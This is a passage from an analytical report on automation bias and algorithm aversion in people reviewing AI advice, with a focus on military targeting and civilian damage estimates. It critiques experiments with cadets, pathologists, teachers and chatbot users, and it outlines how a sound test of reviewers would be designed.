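| 16 negative consultations | 80 trials with wrong advice and a correct first answer | 20% |
| 36 wrong final answers | 100 trials with wrong advice | 36% |

The 20 per cent rate best describes how easily wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The 1.6 per cent rate describes how often this happens across the whole workload, and it would fall if the software improved, even if reviewers were no more careful. Rosbach and colleagues' 7 per cent rate is a share of all AI-assisted estimates. They note that it resembles the 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical studies, but the resemblance means little unless those studies used the same denominator and a similar share of wrong advice.

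The same issue arises in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), in which West Point cadets classified aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after receiving advice. Cadets changed their answers to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier trials with AI advice. The estimate is 8.3 per cent when only trials on which the advice was wrong are counted, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

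Kahn and colleagues' count of algorithm aversion seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The study counted correct advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it, and as "rejected" otherwise. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they report 516 trials, close to the 524 that the design should have produced if trials with agreeing advice were included.

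To test for omission errors, an experimenter could leave a clinic off the software's map but keep it visible in the photographs. If 30 per cent of reviewers with the map miss the clinic, compared with 12 per cent of those without it, the software raises the miss rate by 18 percentage points. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

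Rare errors also require large experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4 and 8 per cent, a study needs about 550 trials with wrong advice in each group. That assumes the trials are independent, but a reviewer who makes one error is more likely to make others. If each reviewer completes ten such trials and the correlation between one person's errors is 0.1, the study needs about 1,050 in each group. Rosbach and colleagues found 19 negative consultations in 280 estimates made under time pressure, and 19 in 280 made without it. Even if the estimates were independent, these equal counts would be compatible with time pressure raising or lowering the rate by up to about four percentage points.

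Experimenters can collect errors faster by making the advice wrong more often, but this may change how people behave. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how readily reviewers would accept a rare mistake from a system they have learned to trust.

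### What a test of damage estimates would need

Rosbach and colleagues could compare estimates with cells that experts had marked in each image. A damage estimate can't be checked this way because it is a forecast. Suppose a building is empty on four nights out of five and holds 25 people on the fifth, and an attack would kill everyone inside. If nobody can tell which night it is, the expected number of deaths is 5. An attack would kill either 0 or 25 people, so a sound estimate of 5 would look wrong whatever happened.

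Researchers could get a defensible true value by building a simulated town in which they know who is where at each hour. They would simulate each attack many times and take the average number of deaths, which would be only as accurate as their model of the weapon's effects. Records of actual attacks are more realistic, but they cover only attacks that someone approved, and investigators may have missed some of the dead. With real cases, researchers should compare average estimates with average outcomes over many similar attacks. Whoever establishes the true values must not see the software's estimates first, because those estimates could anchor their judgment too.

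A test of the effect would randomly assign trained reviewers to four groups. One would work without the software's figure, one would see it from the start, and one would see it after giving their own estimate. The fourth would estimate twice without advice, to show how much people change their estimates on a second look. The software's figures should include accurate estimates, overestimates and underestimates, and the researchers should decide in advance which trials to exclude and which denominators to use. Reviewers would also need access to evidence that could expose a wrong figure, such as recent footage of families moving in. A log of what they opened would help distinguish reviewers who never opened the footage from those who opened it and kept the figure.

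Finally, the test should record what reviewers decide as well as the number they give. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that anchors strongly shifted doctors' estimates of risk but did not change their choice of treatment. But if even a small shift moves a damage estimate across the casualty cut-off value, it can change who makes the decision.

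## Experiments on identifying targets and deciding to strike

Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks, and even fewer have used military participants. The experiments measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In one simulation, people usually reversed a decision to kill when a robot disagreed with them, while in another experiment Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted human officers. A study of American cadets shows how much a result can depend on what researchers count.

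### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, to take a survey experiment. The cadets were all in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from an identical 2022 experiment, which had surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. These 702 were the participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

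Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly. In the most difficult rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features.

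After giving a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation and could change their minds. It came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so the AI was wrong about half the time even when its description was favourable. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and learned that their team could not reach them.

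In the main result, which covers the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). In both analyses, the public made the mistake a little more than twice as often as cadets.

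Even the second denominator includes rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and half the advice was wrong, a rough estimate is that wrong advice overturned about 10 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and about 35 per cent of the public's.

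| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The last row could be well off, because the time limit may have made first answers less accurate than in practice.

The published rates of algorithm aversion are almost the same in the two groups, at 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. As the previous section explained, these figures seem to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed, so they could hide a difference in how often each group rejected a correction. Under the same assumptions, cadets would have received correct AI advice in about 258 rounds, and they kept their first answer in 229 of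 them. In about 199 rounds that first answer would already have been right. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the AI could have corrected a mistake, and cadets kept the mistake in about 30 of them, or half. For the public, the same calculation gives about 304 out of 382, or four-fifths.

The estimate for cadets would range from just over a third to two-thirds if they received correct advice in ten more or ten fewer rounds than assumed. Still, the cadets may have been considerably better than the public at accepting correct advice, even though the published rates are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not make them less averse to algorithms, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Neither conclusion is reliable if a large share of the responses counted as aversion came from people who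 agreed with the AI.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues considered whether future officers might rely on software more than civilians do, because modern combat rewards speed, or less, because their training makes them more careful. The results support the second prediction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI are responsible, but accept that their experiment can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. The cadets also knew more about AI, with 14 per cent answering both of the survey's quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28 per cent of the 9,000 people in the earlier study.

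However, part of the same analysis counts against knowledge of AI as the explanation. It included an "AI background" score for each participant, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The score did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

Skill at recognising aircraft may matter more. Guessing between two answers gives an average score of 50 per cent, so the public's 52 per cent suggests that many of them had barely learned the task. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source described as extensively tested. The gap remained when the researchers also adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has almost a one in five chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment removes only part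 of the difference in skill.

The three years between the surveys could also have affected the result. Kahn and colleagues argue that they did not, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They are right about recognising aircraft, but people's responses to AI advice might still depend on such knowledge. Their claim about the average person's understanding is an assumption, and they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools after 2022. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public lived in nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. Cadets may also have tried harder at a task that resembled their future work.

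Even if training does explain the gap, the result may not apply to serving officers. An officer who has used a targeting system for months and found it nearly always right may check it less than a cadet who first encounters it in a 12-minute survey. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches of the military. The experiment also gives no evidence on omission errors, such as failing to notice an enemy aircraft that the software hadn't flagged.

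The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public changed their answers about equally often whatever the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as well-judged trust. In this experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy and the cadets had no way to check it, although it is generally sensible to put more trust in a tested system. If a developer exaggerated how well it had tested a system, officers who pay attention to such claims could be easier to mislead than people who ignore them.

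The absolute rates of switching are uncertain. The discussion of results gives 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but the summary statistics give 14 and 23 per cent. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

### Experience with AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed their 2022 experiment to compare people with very different amounts of experience with AI. They surveyed adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, though only city dwellers in China and Russia. They wanted a broader sample because much of the earlier research had not involved AI, had concentrated on pilots or had used narrow samples. The earlier work they cite includes a 2004 study by the engineer Mary Cummings of automated aids for redirecting missiles in flight.

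In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too readily, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most experience. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could turn a reviewer who distrusts a system into one who trusts it too much.

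Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along this curve than the comparable public, with an average AI background of 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would fit the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. AI background did not predict errors in the cadet study, but that analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed one that changed direction.

But the curve compares people with different amounts of experience instead of tracking the same people as they learn, and those who seek out AI may differ from others in ways that affect how they take advice. The measure of experience also has little to do with targeting. It includes whether a person can program, has used a translation app or can tell which everyday applications use AI, so an officer could score highly without ever having seen a targeting system fail. In the original study, actual knowledge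 made up a fifth of the score, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged under uncertainty whether they were looking at enemy combatants or civilians, then decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave an opinion that agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identifications and decisions in most cases, which reduced their accuracy.

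The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the robot's form affected trust. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether a human-like robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one. A plain targeting display might therefore have nearly as much influence as a robot, although neither experiment used real targeting software.

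Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed, whether or not the participant's first answer had been right, so comparing their "most cases" directly with the cadets' 3.9 per cent would be misleading. Advice that is right half the time at random contradicts about half of all first answers. The two sets of switching rates in the aircraft study therefore imply that cadets changed their minds in 13 to 28 per cent of disagreements, and the public in 23 to 46 per cent. Both groups changed their minds less often than the participants in the simulated decisions to kill.

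Uncertainty may explain part of the remaining difference. People in the simulation could rarely be sure what they had seen, while half of the aircraft rounds gave participants enough information to be sure. If uncertainty does contribute, software will influence reviewers most when images are poor, which is also when the software is more likely to be wrong.

Both robot experiments compared one version of the robot with another, so they can't show whether people would have deferred just as much to a human adviser. Holbrook and colleagues also did not recruit soldiers. The experiments do show that a person can make a grave decision and abandon it moments later without any new evidence about the target.

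### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The largest experimental study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points towards distrust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision support system that a military had used for targeting.

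The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experiment in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. It is designed to test whether participants defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer people because AI has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its mistakes.

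Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

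These results matter because they come from military personnel in a country whose forces reportedly use such systems. They also contradict the common assumption that officers will trust a machine more than a colleague. But Shereshevsky describes a comparison between two sources of information, which can't show whether participants relied on either source more than its accuracy warranted.

Suppose that 60 per cent of reviewers approve a strike when an officer proposes it and 45 per cent when software does. If the target is a school and the file contains evidence of this, nearly half the reviewers followed a wrong recommendation from the software. They trusted the software too much, even though they trusted it less than they trusted the officer. If the target is a rocket store and the strike is lawful, the same percentages might instead show algorithm aversion. To distinguish excessive trust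 from algorithm aversion, an experiment needs some cases in which the recommendation is wrong and participants have evidence that could reveal the error.

The effect of additional information can also be explained in more than one way. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a reader who summarised the paper in a comment under Schneier's post. They may have used this data to check the target, or the additional detail may have made the software seem more credible. Either would bring approval rates closer together, but only checking the target would help a reviewer catch a wrong one.

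A simulated decision also leaves out the months of routine use and the pressure to produce targets that might encourage automation bias in a real operations room. The Israeli participants' distrust may therefore reflect how people approach a system before they get used to it.

### Trusting information but not advice

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. Nobody reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer deaths were better.

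These comments suggest that people may treat questions of fact differently from moral questions. A reviewer might argue hard about whether a strike is worth 12 expected deaths, but accept without checking that the building is a rocket store and that 12 is the right number. That reviewer would seem sceptical of the machine while relying on it for the facts. No experiment described here tests this directly. In the simulated decisions to kill, participants changed their decisions as well as their identifications, which suggests that resistance to a machine's moral advice has limits. Written explanations are also weak evidence about influence, because people may not notice that advice has changed their minds.

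### What officers say about trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) instead reports a survey of attitudes, conducted in October 2023 among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. The questions concerned AI for strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis, not the identification of individual targets.

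Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, stayed partly under human control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Differences between ranks were small. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

The results show that officers have thought-out preferences about AI, but an officer can sincerely prefer human control and still approve a wrong label at the end of a night shift. Lushenko notes that trust may amount to overreliance, and that people in the military are under strong social pressure to give the answer their leaders favour. He expects the same attitudes at the tactical level, where officers choose individual targets. That is plausible, but he also cites research in which soldiers distinguished between AI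 on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

Too little trust can also cause problems. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which summarises the survey, gives the example of targets taking longer to approve. The delay is worthwhile, though, if reviewers use the time to discover something important, such as a family in the building.

The cadet study measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people, and the two did not match well. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 27 points. Cadets were more likely than the public to call AI dangerous, but also more likely to find it exciting. Overall trust scores were nearly equal, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public.

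That score did not predict who followed wrong advice in the aircraft task. It was based on seven general statements about AI, so a questionnaire about a particular targeting system might predict this better. Until someone shows that it does, an armed force that wants to know which of its reviewers will accept a wrong label has to test them with wrong labels.

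## Experiments with scores, estimates and rankings in other professions

Researchers have studied automated advice far more in civilian work than in war. In the 1992 flight simulator study described earlier, most pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, although their instruments contradicted its advice. A reviewer of a damage estimate has to judge a quantity, often without such clear evidence of an error. Recent experiments with doctors and teachers more closely resemble that task.

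### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

The closest civilian match to a damage estimate is the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge the percentage by eye and often disagree. If they judge that a sample is above the 25 per cent minimum for a DNA test when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. A damage estimate has a similar effect when an armed force compares it with a casualty cut-off value.

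The 28 participants all worked with pathology samples, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. Each made estimates from 20 images, first alone and later with AI, and half the images in both rounds came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI model instead of inventing its mistakes. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and applied it to images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Targeting software could fail in a similar way if its developers trained it on one region and an army used it in another.

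The table shows how far the estimates were from the true percentage on average.

| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Overall, the average error fell from 14.4 points to 12.0, a statistically significant improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images a second time.

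The average improved even though negative consultations (38, or 7 per cent of AI-assisted estimates) outnumbered corrections (29). This is possible because the average includes every percentage point of change, while the counts of negative consultations and corrections include only estimates that crossed the 25 per cent threshold. Software could likewise make an armed force's damage estimates more accurate on average, and the force could still refer more attacks to the wrong level of command.

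The AI's advice usually did not move the pathologists' assessments across the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct, and concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias.

In the regression, the pathologists' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without a countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with one. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this shift as stronger anchoring under time pressure, but some of it may have been sensible. Working alone, the pathologists made errors about 13 per cent larger when they had to hurry. If 0.41 was the right weight for the AI without a countdown, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, the formula for combining two estimates gives the AI a weight of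 0.47 under the countdown, which accounts for nearly all of the observed change. This could also explain why time pressure mattered here but not in the river-length experiments, where the hints were always wrong by a factor of two.

The countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that haste made the errors more severe. The evidence is weak, because the 19 errors in each group varied widely in size. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points smaller under time pressure to 21 points larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same experiment, also reports that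 pathologists relied more on the AI in the harmful cases when they were hurried (0.65 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but chance could easily explain that difference too.

The AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as a sign that people could not fully disregard poor advice. The pathologists may have been able to tell good advice from bad, but a second look at the image could also produce most of this pattern. A pathologist who looked again would tend to move towards the truth, and so towards whichever earlier estimate was closer to it. With the invented values from the earlier worked example, a pathologist who ignored the AI completely would show weights of 0.76 for good advice and 0.17 for bad, though those values can't be used to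 correct the results.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four bands of experience. Relying on it less would protect them from bad advice, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it could also lead them to neglect good advice. Participants were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they felt more confident. It is unclear whether people follow the AI because they feel sure, or feel sure because their answer is close to the AI's.

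### Mistakes that software confirms

A negative consultation begins with a correct judgement, so the measure leaves out people who were wrong from the start and then received a similar wrong answer from software. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, and studied it with the same tumour-cell task. When the AI's estimate was close to a pathologist's own mistaken one, the pathologist tended to align more with the AI and become more confident. The countdown increased reliance on the AI in general but weakened this pattern.

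They also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used AI to assess the risk that ear infections would return. False confirmation, in which the AI agreed with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, accounted for two-thirds of all errors, and almost none of the doctors then changed their diagnosis. The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, because the doctors had made them before seeing its answer. To tell whether the AI's agreement did harm, researchers would need to know how many doctors would have corrected themselves without it.

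This matters for damage estimates because an analyst and a piece of software may make the same mistake from the same footage, as in the earlier basement example. A test for negative consultations alone would miss this mistake, because the analyst never abandoned a correct answer.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Experts can also rely too little on software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI did not have did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

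These two mistakes can be connected. Software that is more accurate than the reviewer should get more weight when their errors overlap (see the earlier table of best weights), so a reviewer who overlooks the overlap will give it too little weight.

The benefit from context supports the earlier point that reviewers help most when they have information the software lacks, for example that a funeral is taking place that afternoon.

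In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants adjusted their judgments too little in response to AI predictions, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer who gives the software's answer little weight has therefore not necessarily checked the case carefully. If targeting reviewers behave the same way, they will scrutinise a label with a 95 per cent confidence score less than one with 60 per cent, and mistakes in high-confidence labels will be harder to catch.

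People in other professions also follow algorithmic advice in some cases and resist it in others. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54 per cent of the way from their own estimate to an algorithm's. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites Nazaretsky and colleagues, who found teachers reluctant to follow an AI that contradicted what they believed about their students. It also cites an experiment in which specialists failed to reject many of the false labels researchers had deliberately added to images of dividing cells. Advice may influence people more when they have no strong view of the case than when it contradicts their view, but these studies can't confirm this because they used different tasks and measures.

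### Teachers correcting wrong marks

A military reviewer often receives a finished answer and has to decide whether to change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied a similar decision with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so the teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, where the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, where the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they told the teacher that the mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

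Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the error in place when they believed a harsh mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22 per cent, or 0.30 of a point, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 of a point, or 14 per cent. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, does not exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The researchers do report that the two effects differed significantly when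 they analysed harsh and lenient marks together.

Whatever the source, teachers on average fell well short of a full correction, even though the list showed which answers were right. The experiment can't show how much the 5 influenced them, because every teacher saw it before marking the work. Goulas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to anchoring on the 5, but some teachers may have thought that a weak exercise deserved more than 2 out of 10.

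Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for about 73 per cent of the AI's effect on the correction of harsh marks. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after deciding on a mark, so they may have been justifying their decisions. The researchers call the analysis suggestive.

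The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks only among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers. They also fit poorly with the view that familiarity with AI protected the West Point cadets.

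It isn't clear what corresponds to a harsh mark in targeting. A "hostile" label is harsh on the person it describes, and reviewers might see it as the work of a competent system. A high damage estimate is also harsh, in that it counts against the plan, but it protects civilians. The experiment is a good reason for armed forces to test reviewers on errors in both directions, because reviewers who correct one kind may accept the other, though it does not show which kind they would accept.

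### Consulting a chatbot

The highest rates of following wrong advice come from laboratory puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of this kind of question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

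In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Orland reports in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time across all three experiments.

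These percentages exaggerate the assistant's influence, because many people who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it. People working alone got 54.2 per cent of the questions wrong, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to come up with on their own. Comparing accuracy between groups gives a better measure of its influence.

| Condition | Correct answers |
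|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong answers from the assistant lowered accuracy by an average of 14.3 percentage points, including questions on which people never opened it. If the assistant had no effect on those questions, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people consulted it. This is a large effect, but about a third of what one might infer from the figure of 79.8 per cent. On the same assumption, right answers raised accuracy by about 46 points when people consulted the assistant.

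Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They argue that it goes beyond automation bias because people stop reasoning altogether. Their main results do not establish this, because someone who checked the explanation and missed the flaw would give the same answer as someone who never checked. Participants also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, so at least some were thinking about what they read. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be sensible when a system is better than the person using it.

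Access to the assistant also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. A commander who judged a target by a reviewer's confidence could therefore be misled, because the software might have raised that confidence without making the reviewer more accurate.

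In the puzzle experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but a score for general trust in AI did not predict this in the cadet study. The puzzle experiment let people choose whether to consult the assistant, so trust had more opportunity to affect the result. Military reviewers usually see the software's output whether or not they ask for it.

### Ranked lists and missing cases

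Courts, child-welfare offices and employers also use software to score or rank cases. The experiments with pathologists, teachers and puzzles provide little evidence about ranked lists, because participants saw every case they were assigned. A ranking, like the target lists described earlier, can cause harm before anyone makes a judgement, because people may never see the cases at the bottom.

Suppose a child-welfare office receives 200 reports in a week and has time to examine only the 40 that its software ranks highest. Ten of the 200 reports concern children in serious danger. If the software places seven of those ten in the top 40, staff will miss the other three even if they assess every case they examine correctly. An audit of those 40 decisions would find no mistakes. To find the missed cases, auditors would have to look at the other 160 reports, and a random sample of 20 would have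 only about a one in three chance of including any of the three.

To measure the effect of a ranked list, an experiment would have to show different reviewers the same cases in different random orders, leave some cases out for some reviewers, and count what each group missed. Testing how well people respond to individual scores can't replace such an experiment.

### From clinics and classrooms to targeting

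The civilian experiments are useful partly because the researchers knew the right answers. Experts had marked the cells, the teachers had a list of correct answers, and each puzzle had one solution. Participants could, in principle, have found the error from what was on their screens. A targeting reviewer may be unable to, because drone footage does not show who is in a basement. Wrong estimates could then be more common than in the experiments, but fewer of them would be due to automation bias, which occurs only when the reviewer had evidence they could have used.

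The target may also belong to an enemy who is trying to deceive the software. An armed group can move rockets into an ordinary-looking building, put decoys elsewhere and change its methods when it notices a pattern in the strikes. A reviewer may have good reason to trust a system that was right last month, but that trust will be misplaced if the enemy has since adapted. None of the civilian experiments described here tested people against an opponent. In the pathology experiment, the AI did badly on some images because they came from unfamiliar collections, not because anyone had chosen them to fool it.

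Feedback is also likely to be worse in war. A student who gets 5 for work that deserves 8 can ask the teacher to look again. The people best placed to point out a wrong damage estimate may be dead, and investigators may not reach the site. Reviewers who seldom hear about mistakes could come to believe that a system makes very few. Good feedback would probably help but may not be enough. In one of Shaw and Nave's later experiments, people did worse with a faulty assistant even when they learned after each question whether they were right and could earn money for correct answers.

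The stakes are far higher in targeting, but it is hard to know which way this would change the results. The Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, and no student received the marks they gave. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have worked less carefully than they do with patients. A reviewer who knows that people may die could check more thoroughly, but could also prefer the software's figure because it would be easier to defend in an inquiry, as many Canadian judges and lawyers said of risk scores. Rejecting a correct output in wartime may also have serious consequences, such as leaving a launcher free to fire, whereas a pathologist who is unsure can often ask for another sample.

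Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Targeting staff with a long queue may be in a similar position, able to spend longer on a difficult case only by giving less time to others. An experiment that sets a fixed deadline for each image does not capture that choice.

A session with 20 images also cannot show how months of use affect a person's skills. Shaw and Nave cite research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. If the same happened to analysts, a test of new reviewers would overstate how reliable human checking would be a year later.

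These differences mean that the percentages cannot be carried over to targeting. Applying the pathologists' 7 per cent to 1,000 damage estimates would predict 70 negative consultations, but that rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often people start out right and how many cases lie close to the threshold, all of which would be different there. The civilian studies give better grounds for expecting that experienced reviewers will not be immune to wrong advice, since pathologists with many years of practice still crossed the threshold after receiving it. They give equally good grounds for expecting reviewers to reject some correct outputs. An armed force would need its own records of both errors to know which causes more deaths.

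## How civilian damage estimates are made and used

Reviewers need to know how analysts made a damage estimate to decide how far to trust it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method. The US military has since replaced it with a classified version, so current practice may differ. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), published the French method, describing estimation as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

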